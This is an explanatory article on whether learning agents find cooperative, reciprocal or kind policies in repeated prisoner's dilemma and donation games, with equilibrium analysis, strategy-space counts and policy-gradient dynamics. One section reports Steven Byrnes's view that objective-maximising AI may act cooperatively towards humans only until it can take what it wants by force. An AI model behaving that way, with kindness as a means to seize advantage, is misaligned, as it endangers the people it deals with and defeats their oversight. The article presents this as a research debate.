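# How easily learning agents find cooperative and kind policies

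## What it means for cooperation to be easy or hard to find

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. When several agents learn in the same environment, each one's reward depends on what the others do, and an agent could learn behaviours that help the others or behaviours that exploit them. Since at least the 1990s, computer scientists have trained agents on simple games of conflict and cooperation to see which kind they learn. Whether cooperation is "easy to find" is several questions, and their answers can differ even in a very small game.

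An agent learns a policy, which game theorists call a strategy. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, describe the aim of training as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. A reward t steps away has γ^t times the weight of an immediate one, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

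The policy space is the set of all policies the agent could have. An agent that can tell two states apart and has two actions has four deterministic policies, since it picks one of the two actions in each state. With four states it has 16, and with twenty it has over a million. No practical learning method checks them all. Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy gradient methods shift the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. Both start from some policy, usually a random one, and improve it step by step. When several agents learn at once, each agent's updates also change the environment the others are learning in.

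### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoff to the player whose choice is on the left.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R (2) | S (−2) |
| **Defect** | T (4) | P (0) |

R, S, T and P stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Baker (2020) used the numbers in brackets in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*. They also define a donation game, a special case of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by a larger amount b. Here b = 4 and c = 2, so T = b = 4, R = b − c = 2, P = 0 and S = −c = −2.

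Defecting earns a player 2 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, but two defectors get nothing, while two cooperators get 2 each. Games in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if all act selfishly, are called social dilemmas. Baker splits the temptation to defect into greed, the gain from defecting against a cooperator (T > R), and fear, the loss from cooperating with a defector (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both. A related game, Stag Hunt, has only fear, so a player who is sure its partner will cooperate has no reason to defect.

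A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no single agent can gain by changing only its own. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has exactly one, mutual defection. In Stag Hunt, both mutual defection and mutual cooperation are equilibria. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) defines a social dilemma more strictly, as a game in which no pair of fully cooperative policies is an equilibrium, so Stag Hunt does not qualify.

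Repeating the prisoner's dilemma makes cooperation possible, provided the players don't know when the game will end. If they know which round is last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Baker's training games stopped after each round with probability 0.1, which gives ten rounds on average and is equivalent to an endless game with a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

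Suppose one player now uses Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. A partner that always cooperates can expect 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, while one that defects from the start gets 4 once and then nothing. Cooperating is at least as good a reply as defecting whenever γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is 0.5 with these payoffs and c/b in any donation game. Two Grim Trigger players are therefore in equilibrium and collect the full rewards of cooperation. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither gains by being the only one to cooperate.

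The folk theorem generalises this. If players care enough about the future, any feasible average payoffs can be sustained in some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the other can hold it to. There are infinitely many of these equilibria, good and bad, and the theorem does not predict which one a pair of learners will reach.

The best-known cooperative strategy is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It does well with cooperators and loses to a constant defector only in the first round. Lerer and Peysakhovich write that two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium, because the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate always. That seems too strong, because unconditional cooperation earns exactly the same against tit-for-tat as tit-for-tat does. Neither player gains by switching, and when γ is at least c/b,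 the pair meets the ordinary definition of an equilibrium. But the tie matters for learning, because the rewards don't stop a tit-for-tat player from drifting into unconditional cooperation, which a defector can then exploit.

### Four questions in one small game

*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of the repeated game small enough to work through by hand. Each player can tell only whether both cooperated in the last round, so each has four possible policies, which makes 16 possible pairs of policies.

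| Policy | After mutual cooperation | After anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Always-Cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Grim Trigger | cooperate | defect |
| Anti-Grim Trigger | defect | cooperate |
| Always-Defect | defect | defect |

This version of Grim Trigger responds only to the previous round. The players also occasionally act at random, so two of them can return to cooperation by chance after a defection.

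*What share of the policies cooperate?* Two of the four policies keep cooperating once both players have cooperated, so 4 of the 16 pairs can sustain mutual cooperation. In richer games, the share depends heavily on which strategies one includes and how one defines success.

*Is cooperation stable once reached?* Of those four pairs, only Grim Trigger against itself is an equilibrium. Two Always-Cooperate players do at least as well together, but either would do better by defecting. Grim Trigger is also stable only for a middle range of discount factors. With T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.2, S = 0 and a random choice in one round out of ten, the formulas of Martucci and colleagues give a range of about 0.29 to 0.97. Below that range, players are impatient enough to defect for the immediate gain. Above it, a player is so patient that it does better to keep cooperating after a breakdown, in case its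 partner cooperates by accident and cooperation resumes, but a player that cooperates regardless is easy to exploit.

Cooperation is easier to find when learning reaches it from more starting points. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which a given learning rule leads to it. Suppose first that a player who revises its policy switches straight to the best reply. Within the middle range, the best reply to Grim Trigger is Grim Trigger, and the best reply to each of the other three policies is Always-Defect. A pair that starts with two Grim Triggers (1 case in 16) stays there. A pair with no Grim Trigger (9 cases) ends in mutual defection, even if both players start out cooperating unconditionally. In the remaining 6 cases, the player with Grim Trigger should abandon it and the other should adopt it. The outcome depends on who moves first, so half of these cases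 end in cooperation. The overall chance of cooperation is therefore 1/16 + 3/16, or one in four.

Martucci and colleagues then changed only the size of the learning step. Their gradual learners keep a running estimate of how much better defecting is than cooperating in each state, move it slightly towards its new value after each batch of play, and switch action when it crosses zero. The payoffs, best replies and equilibria stay the same, but the chance of ending in cooperation can now range from 1/16 to 3/4, because the order in which players switch depends on how large the payoff differences are. When one player starts at Always-Defect and the other at Grim Trigger, abrupt learners cooperate half the time, whereas gradual learners' probability of cooperating approaches 1 as the discount factor nears 1 and random moves become rare. With other payoffs and settings, gradual learning favours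 defection.

Finding cooperation in this game takes hardly any data, skill or design. Cooperation is a single labelled action, and the two states record how the partner behaved earlier, which is the one fact a reciprocator needs. Lerer and Peysakhovich show that in their two video-like games, where the current screen doesn't record this, an agent that sees only that screen cannot sustain cooperation. A designer has to give the agent memory, and even then it is still an equilibrium for both agents to always defect.

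Other work also shows how much these answers can differ. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is stable even in a single round. For this game, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, described each player by one number, its probability of cooperating, so that every pair of policies is a point in a square with the two stable equilibria at opposite corners. Ordinary policy gradient reached the cooperative corner from 27% of a grid of 441 starting points. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, it succeeded in 8 of 100 runs. They also trained neural networks on a task from Overcooked, a cooking game in which two agents have to coordinate, and the median run scored zero under every method they tried. This is more likely because the agents never learned to do the task than because of greed or fear.

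The starting point can matter for whole populations too. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) proves that when agents almost never cooperate after a defection, the same learning rule leads a wide range of starting populations to either tit-for-tat or constant defection, depending on how reciprocal the agents were at the start. Payoffs and patience also affect the outcome. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) studies a model in which strategies spread when they earn more than average. In this model, payoffs and patience affect both whether a cooperative equilibrium exists and the size of its basin of attraction, the set of starting populations that lead to it.

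A claim that cooperation is rare or common predicts nothing about trained agents unless it specifies a learning rule and a distribution of starting points. The 27% for Stag Hunt applies to policy gradient on an even grid of starting points, and would change with a different learning rule or distribution.

### Cooperation, reciprocity and kindness

Researchers have not agreed on what makes an agent cooperative, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's course material *4 Cooperative Agents* lists a formal definition as a topic of ongoing research. Lerer and Peysakhovich count policies as cooperative when they maximise the sum of both players' payoffs, which works well for symmetric games but less well where people care how the total is divided. For most purposes, it is enough to define cooperation loosely as acting so that everyone does better than if all acted selfishly. Reciprocity is cooperation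 that depends on how the other agent has behaved. Kindness is benefiting another agent at some cost to oneself, even when the other can neither reward nor punish.

Two Always-Cooperate players and two tit-for-tat players produce the same unbroken record of cooperation, so an observer who only watches two trained agents play each other can't tell which kind they are. Baker therefore ran a separate test that matched each trained agent against a fixed policy that always defects and another that always cooperates, then compared how often the agent defected against each. An agent that defects more against the defector is reciprocating, while one that defects equally often against both is cooperating naively or defecting indiscriminately.

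A test of kindness would need a different kind of partner, one that cannot act. Suppose an agent can give up 2 units of reward so that such a partner receives 4. No discount factor makes this worthwhile to an agent that values only its own reward, because the partner can neither reciprocate nor retaliate. The folk theorem does not help here, since its cooperative equilibria depend on the threat of losing something. Evidence that learners readily become reciprocal therefore applies to agents that can hurt each other, and extending it to the powerless requires a further argument.

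### Will it be found, or must it be built?

One view is that capable learners will find cooperation because it benefits them. The folk theorem gives this view some support. In a long relationship, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, and both players prefer it to mutual defection. Evolution also produced cooperating cells and cooperating people without anyone designing them. Emmett Shear, a founder of the AI start-up Softmax, holds a strong version of this view. In an exchange reproduced in *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*, he argued that once agents are in a "shared attractor basin", getting smarter helps them stay aligned with one another, though every agent has to realign itself continually. Softmax's *Scaling alignment* says that entering the basin requires a very general learning process, "something as powerful as evolution or culture", so the company does not treat this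 step as easy.

The opposing view is that cooperation is hard to find unless someone deliberately designs for it. The modest form of this view rests on training results. Baker observes that reinforcement learners often miss cooperative equilibria that would give them higher reward. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of "brain-like" AI, goes much further in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He argues that algorithms built to find whatever actions maximise an objective are ruthless by default, and that nobody yet knows how to write a reward that makes them otherwise. He thinks humans are an exception because evolution gave them social instincts, and that present language models are another because they get their abilities mostly by imitating people.

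The two camps are partly talking about different things. Byrnes accepts, in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, that advanced AI systems will at first benefit from acting cooperatively towards humans. He doubts that they will continue once they could take what they want by force, and he distinguishes real kindness from kind behaviour as a means to an end. The person debating Shear raised a similar point, asking whether a shared basin can be stable if attackers have too great an advantage over defenders. The donation game implicitly assumes that a wronged partner can withhold b in later rounds, which is why cooperation holds there when γ ≥ c/b. An agent strong enough to take b anyway, or to prevent later rounds, loses nothing by defecting.

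## How much of the policy space is cooperative

In the game that Martucci and colleagues analysed, two of the four policies could sustain cooperation, and only Grim Trigger was stable. A player that remembers more of the game has many more policies available. Game theorists have calculated the exact share of cooperative policies for some of these larger spaces.

### Counting deterministic strategies

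A player that remembers one round and never randomises can tell four outcomes apart, so it has 2⁴ = 16 strategies. With two rounds of memory, there are 16 outcomes and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 strategies. With three, there are 64 outcomes and 2⁶⁴, or about 1.84 × 10¹⁹, strategies.

In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) searched these spaces for strategies with two properties. Their game never ends, players care about their average payoff, and each player very rarely does the opposite of what it intended.

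A strategy is *efficient* if, when two players both use it, the share of rounds in which both cooperate approaches 1 as the error rate approaches 0. Always-Cooperate is efficient, but tit-for-tat is not, because one error starts a run of alternating retaliation that only another error can end.

A *rival* strategy never lets the other player earn more than its own player does, whatever strategy the opponent uses and however much it remembers. We can test a strategy against every possible opponent by searching a graph for loops. Each point in the graph is a remembered history, and each arrow is a possible next round, leading to another point. An arrow scores −1 if the player cooperates while the opponent defects, +1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. An opponent can stay ahead in the long run only by going round a loop with a negative total, so a strategy with no such loop is a rival.

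Murase and Baek call a strategy with both properties a friendly rival. Every friendly rival is also a partner strategy, meaning that no opponent can earn more than the reward for mutual cooperation, R. This is because the two players' payoffs add up to at most 2R, and the opponent's payoff never exceeds the friendly rival's. Some partner strategies are not friendly rivals. Always-Cooperate is efficient but is not a partner strategy, because a defector earns far more than R against it.

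| Rounds remembered | Strategies | Efficient | Rival | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Two | 65,536 | 7,639 | 2,144 | 8 |
| Three | 1.84 × 10¹⁹ | | | 7.02 × 10¹² |

The top row has few enough strategies to check by hand. The efficient strategies are Always-Cooperate, a strategy that defects only after mutual defection, and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round. The rivals are the four strategies that defect both after being exploited and after mutual defection, including Always-Defect, tit-for-tat and Grim Trigger.

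The two groups don't overlap because partners must forgive accidental defections, rivals must punish deliberate ones, and a player that remembers only one round can't tell which is which. Suppose two players with the same rival strategy are cooperating and one defects by mistake. The other must defect in response, or an opponent could exploit it forever. If the player who made the mistake defects as well, both are stuck in mutual defection. If it cooperates, the roles swap and the players take turns exploiting each other. Either way, they need another mistake to return to cooperation.

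A second round of memory helps only a little. About 12% of memory-two strategies are efficient and 3% are rivals. If the two properties were independent, about 250 strategies would have both, but only eight do. One of the eight, TFT-ATFT, plays tit-for-tat until it defects from mutual cooperation by mistake, then does the opposite of what tit-for-tat prescribes until cooperation resumes. The wronged player gets to exploit the player who made the mistake exactly once in return.

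The obvious shortcut after a mistake is for the player who slipped to accept one round of punishment, after which both cooperate. This can be exploited if players remember only two rounds. Suppose Bob defects, accepts his punishment, and then defects again just as Alice returns to cooperation. Over the last two rounds, Alice has defected and then cooperated, while Bob has cooperated and then defected. Alice would remember the same moves if *she* had slipped and Bob had punished her, so she cooperates, and Bob has exploited her twice and been punished only once. With three rounds of memory, Alice can tell the two cases apart, so the shortcut is safe. It is the most common way the memory-three strategies recover from a mistake.

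The seven trillion friendly rivals make up one in 2.6 million memory-three strategies. Whether that makes them hard to find depends on how a learner looks for them, as two simulations by the same researchers show. In the 2020 paper, each new mutant was a friendly rival called CAPRI with probability 0.01, and otherwise a strategy that reacted only to the opponent's last move. CAPRI took over under almost all the conditions tested. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) instead drew the mutants from the whole memory-three space. In a population where everyone plays everyone, friendly rivals then made up only about one in a thousand of the strategies in use, though they did spread in populations divided into small groups. One in a thousand is more than chance would produce, but ordinary efficient strategies or ordinary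 rivals were usually good enough and far more numerous.

### Strategies that randomise

Most learning agents choose actions with some probability, so their policies form a continuous space, and we measure parts of it by volume. A memory-one strategy is four numbers (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄), the probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, where the player's own move comes first. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is (1, 0, 0, 1).

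A self-cooperator has p₁ = 1, so two of them that start by cooperating never stop. A self-defector has p₄ = 0, so two of them that start by defecting never stop. Akin (2013), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out which self-cooperators are in equilibrium with themselves when players care about their long-run average payoff. The proof rests on a simple fact. A player can't stop cooperating twice without starting again in between, so over a long game it stops about as often as it starts. If v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ are the shares of rounds that end in CC, CD, DC and DD, then

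v₁(1 − p₁) + v₂(1 − p₂) = v₃p₃ + v₄p₄.

This holds whatever the opponent does. Now let the player be a self-cooperator, so that the first term vanishes. Compared with steady cooperation, the opponent gains T − R in each round in which it exploits the player (CD), loses R − S in each round in which the player exploits it (DC), and loses R − P in each round of mutual defection:

opponent's payoff − R = v₂(T − R) − v₃(R − S) − v₄(R − P).

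Using the first equation to replace v₂ leaves one term in v₃ and one in v₄. The opponent can never gain if neither term is positive, which is Akin's condition:

p₃(T − R) ≤ (1 − p₂)(R − S) and p₄(T − R) ≤ (1 − p₂)(R − P).

Here 1 − p₂ is how reliably the player retaliates, and p₃ and p₄ are how readily it returns to cooperation afterwards. The condition allows forgiveness only in proportion to how reliably the player retaliates. If either inequality fails, either Always-Defect or a strategy that defects only after mutual cooperation can profit. The one exception to the condition is the strategy (1, 1, 0, 0), which always repeats its own last move. It meets both inequalities, but a defector can exploit it indefinitely.

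The same method works for self-defectors. With p₄ = 0, the last term of the first equation vanishes. The opponent's payoff relative to P is

v₁(R − P) + v₂(T − P) − v₃(P − S).

Replacing v₃ gives the counterpart of Akin's condition:

p₃(R − P) ≤ (1 − p₁)(P − S) and p₃(T − P) ≤ (1 − p₂)(P − S).

An opponent can get a self-defector to cooperate only by cooperating first, which lowers the opponent's own payoff in that round. Each such round succeeds with probability p₃, and the resulting cooperation ends in any given round with probability 1 − p₁ or 1 − p₂. Mutual defection is stable when the opponent loses more by cooperating first than it gains from the cooperation that follows.

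In the donation game, the conditions depend only on the ratio of benefit to cost, b/c:

- Self-cooperators are stable if p₃ ≤ (b/c)(1 − p₂) and p₄ ≤ (b/c − 1)(1 − p₂).
- Self-defectors are stable if p₃ ≤ (1 − p₁)/(b/c − 1) and p₃ ≤ (1 − p₂)/(b/c).

Tit-for-tat therefore passes at any ratio above 1, while Win-Stay-Lose-Shift needs b/c of at least 2.

The stable share is the fraction of strategies that meet the condition when p₁ = 1 and the other three probabilities are drawn evenly between 0 and 1. With b/c = 3 and x = 1 − p₂, p₃ can be at most 3x and p₄ at most 2x, both capped at 1. The allowed share is therefore 6x² for x below 1/3, 2x for x between 1/3 and 1/2, and 1 for x above 1/2. Integrating over the three ranges gives 2/27 + 5/36 + 1/2, or 71%. For self-defectors with p₃ = y, p₁ can be at most 1 − 2y and p₂ at most 1 − 3y. Integrating (1 − 2y)(1 − 3y) from 0 to 1/3 gives 7/54, or 13%.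 The same method works for other values of b/c.

| b/c | Stable share of self-cooperators | Stable share of self-defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 8% | 39% |
| 1.62 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 46% | 21% |
| 3 | 71% | 13% |
| 5 | 85% | 7% |

The two shares cross at a b/c of about 1.62, the golden ratio. Baker's payoffs have a b/c of 2, which is on the cooperative side. When b/c is close to 1, even slight forgiveness makes exploitation worthwhile. For example, at b/c = 1.2, a self-cooperator that always retaliates can return to cooperation after mutual defection at most 20% of the time.

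### What happens when the payoffs change

In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) derived the same inequalities for evolving populations. They call a strategy robust if natural selection favours no mutant that appears in a population of its users. When selection is strong, this is the same as the strategy being in equilibrium with itself.

They proved that, with one exception, every robust memory-one strategy is a self-cooperator, a self-defector or a self-alternator. (Two self-alternators take turns exploiting each other.) For any other strategy, some small mutation changes the mutant's payoff in proportion to the mutation's size, so either that mutation or its opposite raises the payoff. This argument doesn't apply to self-cooperators, because p₁ can't rise above 1 and the other three probabilities never come into play when self-cooperators meet each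 other. The exception is a set of "equalizers" that give every opponent the same payoff, and populations drift away from these quickly.

Stewart and Plotkin then simulated populations of 100 players who tend to copy whoever earns more. They drew mutants evenly from all memory-one strategies. With b = 3 and c = 1, self-cooperators soon dominated, as expected from 71% against 13%.

In the next simulations, the payoffs could mutate too, and a larger benefit (b) came with a larger cost (c). In the main simulation, b = 1.25c + 1.75, so as c grows, b − c rises but b/c falls. Selection among cooperators favours mutations that raise b − c, the payoff for mutual cooperation. When c reaches 5 and b reaches 8, b − c has risen from 2 to 3, while b/c has fallen from 3 to 1.6, just below the crossing point in the table. Defectors took over, and average payoffs often declined even though mutual cooperation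 would have yielded a higher payoff than before.

Cooperation also collapsed under weak selection, with small mutations, and when payoffs changed much more slowly than strategies. But the collapse depended on how cost and benefit were linked. When the benefit could grow while the cost stayed fixed, cooperation survived. When costs rose faster than benefits, selection pushed both down and cooperation spread. In another version, exploited players could recover part of their loss. The game then stopped being a prisoner's dilemma, and players ended up taking turns.

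A share computed for one set of payoffs may not hold if the agents' behaviour changes those payoffs. The share also depends on how strictly one defines stability. Stewart and Plotkin show that under weak selection, where a slightly worse strategy can take over by chance, no self-defector is robust. The 13% and 39% in the table are for strong selection.

### Longer memories and larger groups

*Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2016) extended the analysis to public-goods games. Each of n players can contribute c to produce a benefit b, which all n share equally. A contributor gets b/n back from its own contribution, so a player gains c − b/n by defecting. With b = 1.2 and c = 1, that gain is 0.4 in a pair and 0.88 in a group of ten. Larger groups also make it harder to aim punishment at one defector. As groups grow, the share of cooperative strategies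 that are robust shrinks relative to the share of defecting strategies that are robust.

Longer memory has the opposite effect. A player that remembers more can respond more effectively to a rare defection, which protects cooperation. Punishing a rare cooperator protects defection much less, because defectors would defect anyway. When Stewart and Plotkin let memory evolve in populations of ten that played in pairs, with b = 1.2, memory lengthened, cooperators displaced defectors, and average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. When all ten played one game together, memory reached only two rounds and defectors stayed ahead.

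"Relative" matters here, because the absolute shares of robust cooperators and robust defectors both fall as memory grows. The conditions in Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, make this easy to see. They studied strategies that react only to the opponent's last n moves, and looked for the partners among them. With n = 1, a partner always cooperates after cooperation, and cooperates after defection with probability at most 1 − c/b. With n = 2, it has four probabilities, of which p(CD) is the one that applies when the opponent cooperated two rounds ago and defected in the last. The strategy is a partner if and only if

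p(CC) = 1, p(CD) + p(DC) ≤ 2 − c/b, and p(DD) ≤ 1 − c/b.

The middle condition comes from an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting. Over two rounds, this opponent earns b[p(CD) + p(DC)] − c, which must not exceed the 2(b − c) it would earn by always cooperating. The last condition ensures that an opponent that always defects also earns no more than it would by always cooperating, and no other opponent needs checking.

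At b/c = 1.2, partners make up 17% of the strategies that always cooperate after one remembered round of cooperation, and 11% of those that do so after two. Among strategies that always defect after remembered defection, 83% are stable with one round of memory and 29% with two. Longer memory therefore makes partners a smaller share of the cooperative strategies, but raises the ratio of partners to stable defectors from about 1:5 to about 3:8.

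Glynatsi and colleagues show that, for strategies that only count the opponent's defections, stable cooperation requires each defection in the last n moves to lower the maximum probability of cooperating by c/(nb), for any memory length n. With b/c = 3 and three remembered rounds, a player can still cooperate up to 89%, 78% and 67% of the time after one, two and three defections, respectively.

In their simulations, populations cooperated at high rates only when partners evolved, and longer memory helped. It helped much less when strategies counted defections but ignored when they happened. In the populations without groups that Murase and Baek simulated in 2023, however, memory made little difference overall, and in one case it hurt. With b/c = 6 and eight players, cooperation was close to 100% with one round of memory and about 80% with three, because the larger space contained mutants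 that could exploit Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and still cooperate with each other. Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022), in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, found that when two players learn against each other, the one with the smaller strategy space can do better. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) points out that there is little history to remember when a relationship is likely to be short.

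### Does a larger share mean easier to find?

The 71% and 13% are shares of two families of strategies, each of which is only one face of a four-dimensional cube. The self-cooperators are the face where p₁ is exactly 1, and the self-defectors are another. A strategy drawn at random from the whole cube has probability zero of lying on either face, so the two percentages don't show how easily learners find cooperation.

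Selection can find a thin family of strategies when nearby strategies already earn some of the reward. Stewart and Plotkin's simulations assign a population to a family when its strategy is within 0.01 of it. Together, these neighbourhoods fill about 2% of the cube, yet populations spent more than 97% of their time in one of the families. The friendly rivals also fill little of the cube, but they mostly go unfound, so volume alone does not predict the result.

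However, strategies near the face differ slightly from those on it. Under the partner conditions for two remembered rounds, p(CD) and p(DC) are interchangeable, but the strategies that evolved in the simulations of Glynatsi and colleagues tended to have a lower p(CD) than p(DC), so they punished at once instead of a round late. Random mutation never produces p(CC) = 1 exactly, and among strategies with, say, p(CC) = 0.99, those that punish at once resist invaders better.

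Volumes have some predictive power in these evolutionary models, largely because the modellers drew mutants evenly from the space. Drawing them differently changes the shares, and no way of weighting the strategies is uniquely correct. Almost every memory-three strategy uses all three rounds of both players' moves, so an even draw would practically never produce one as simple as Always-Defect, which has a chance of one in 2⁶⁴. Murase and Baek therefore first picked at random how many of its own moves and how many of its opponent's moves a mutant would remember, from zero to three each, and then picked a strategy with that memory. This raises the chance of Always-Defect to one in 32. The eight friendly rivals with two rounds of memory come up about eight times in a million, which is twenty times the share that all seven trillion friendly rivals have in an even draw.

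If the learner is a neural network, its architecture makes some policies much more likely than others before training. Mingard and Skalse (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, studied one of the simplest networks, a perceptron, which multiplies each input by a random weight and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. They proved that with n binary inputs, the number of input patterns that produce a 1 is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. Remembering two rounds takes four inputs (two moves by each player), so the policy that always outputs 0 has a probability of 1/16, compared with 1/65,536 if all 65,536 strategies were equally likely.

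A player that remembers one round has only two inputs, its own last move and the opponent's, so one can work out the whole distribution. The table is based on two weights drawn independently from the same distribution, symmetric around zero. If both weights are negative, which happens a quarter of the time, the output is always 0. If both are positive, the output is 1 unless both inputs are 0. When the signs differ, the weight with the larger absolute value determines the output after two 1s.

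| Strategy | Even draw | Perceptron, cooperation coded as 1 | Perceptron, defection coded as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-Defect | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Always-Cooperate | 1/16 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Grim Trigger | 1/16 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the labels 0 and 1 doesn't change the game, but a network that started as Always-Defect a quarter of the time will instead start as Always-Cooperate a quarter of the time. The network can't represent Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, one of the three efficient strategies, under either coding, because a single layer can't compute whether two inputs are equal.

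This toy network exaggerates the problem. A threshold term removes the asymmetry between 0 and 1, and more layers let the network represent Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. But Mingard and Skalse also proved that adding layers of the common ReLU type strengthens the bias towards functions that give nearly the same output for every input. In a repeated game, those functions are policies that mostly ignore what the partner did, so a random network is, if anything, more likely to start with an unconditional policy than a reciprocal one. Counting arguments about the motives of AI systems also need a weighting, so they have the same difficulty.

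Networks trained by policy gradient usually output probabilities, and these often start close to one half in every state. The strategy (½, ½, ½, ½) is neither a self-cooperator nor a self-defector, and is equally far from both faces of the cube. Which way it moves depends on its rewards against its partner and, as in the game of Martucci and colleagues, on the learning rule.

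## Why agents trained on their own reward drift to defection

In the repeated donation game, two neural networks that start out cooperating about half the time in every state usually end up in mutual defection if both are independent learners. An independent learner tries to raise its own reward and treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) points out that researchers know a lot about strategies that sustain cooperation but much less about how players could learn them, especially when both learn at once. The donation game is simple enough to follow the learning step by step.

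### What one update does

A policy-gradient learner keeps a score for each action in each state. The higher an action's score relative to the other's, the more often the agent chooses it. After an episode, the learner goes back over its moves. For each one, it adds up the rewards from that round onwards, then raises the score of the action it took in proportion to that sum and lowers the other action's score by the same amount. The change is smaller for actions that the agent already takes most of the time. This method is called REINFORCE, and *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) writes it out for the prisoner's dilemma. Let π be the probability of cooperating in some state, and let G_C and G_D be the average returns after cooperating and defecting there. The cooperation score then changes on average by

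learning rate × π(1 − π)(G_C − G_D).

Only the difference between the returns from cooperating and defecting matters, and it can be small. Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.95. If both players toss a coin in every round, each earns 1 per round on average, for a discounted return of 20. Cooperating instead of defecting in one round lowers that return by 1. A single episode is far too noisy to reveal this difference, but the noise averages out over thousands of episodes, and the agent learns to defect more often.

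### When cooperating pays

Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p after the learner cooperates, and with probability q after the learner defects. Call p − q the partner's responsiveness. One extra act of cooperation costs the learner c immediately. It also raises the chance that the partner cooperates in the next round by p − q, which is worth γb(p − q) to the learner. Cooperating therefore pays only if

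p − q > c/(γb).

The learner may react to the partner's next move, and the partner may react in turn, but each further act of cooperation has the same cost and the same expected return. These later reactions therefore change the size of the gain or loss but never its sign. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* derives the same threshold for players who care about their long-run average payoff, for whom it is c/b.

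With the numbers above, the threshold is 1/(0.95 × 3), or about 0.35. A partner that cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 60% of the time after defection has a gap of only 0.30, so the best reply is to always defect, even though this partner is very cooperative. A partner that cooperates far less often, 45% of the time after cooperation and 5% after defection, has a gap of 0.40, so the best reply is to cooperate.

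If p and q are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the share of partners above the threshold is (1 − 0.35)²/2, or 21%. The average partner has a responsiveness of zero. For two players with independent random starts, there are three cases:

| Who is responsive enough | Share of pairs | Initial direction of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62% | Both cooperate less |
| Only one | 33% | One cooperates more, the other less |
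| Both | 4% | Both cooperate more |

The middle case is unstable. Suppose Alice is responsive enough and Bob isn't. Bob learns to cooperate more because Alice rewards him for it, while Alice learns to cooperate less because Bob hardly reacts to what she does. As Bob cooperates more, more of Alice's experience comes from rounds that follow his cooperation, so mainly her p falls, and she loses the responsiveness that was teaching Bob to cooperate. Both end up learning to defect unless Bob happens to become responsive enough before Alice stops being so.

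### From coin tosses to mutual defection

The path is easiest to trace for patient players, with γ close to 1. A learner uses its p only after its partner cooperates, and its q only after its partner defects. The formulas in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* imply that p changes in proportion to how often the partner cooperates, and q in proportion to how often the partner defects. Both changes are also multiplied by the same factor, b × (partner's responsiveness) − c, so p and q always rise or fall together.

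Suppose two identical learners start at p = q = 0.5, again with b = 3 and c = 1. Their responsiveness is zero, which is below the threshold of 1/3, so both probabilities fall. For identical players, the change in p is proportional to q and the change in q is proportional to 1 − p. This keeps q² + (1 − p)² constant, so the point (p, q) moves along a circle centred on tit-for-tat (p = 1, q = 0).

| p | q | Responsiveness | Rounds in which each player cooperates |
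|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 41% |
| 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 32% |
| 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 23% |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 13% |
| 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 | 0% |

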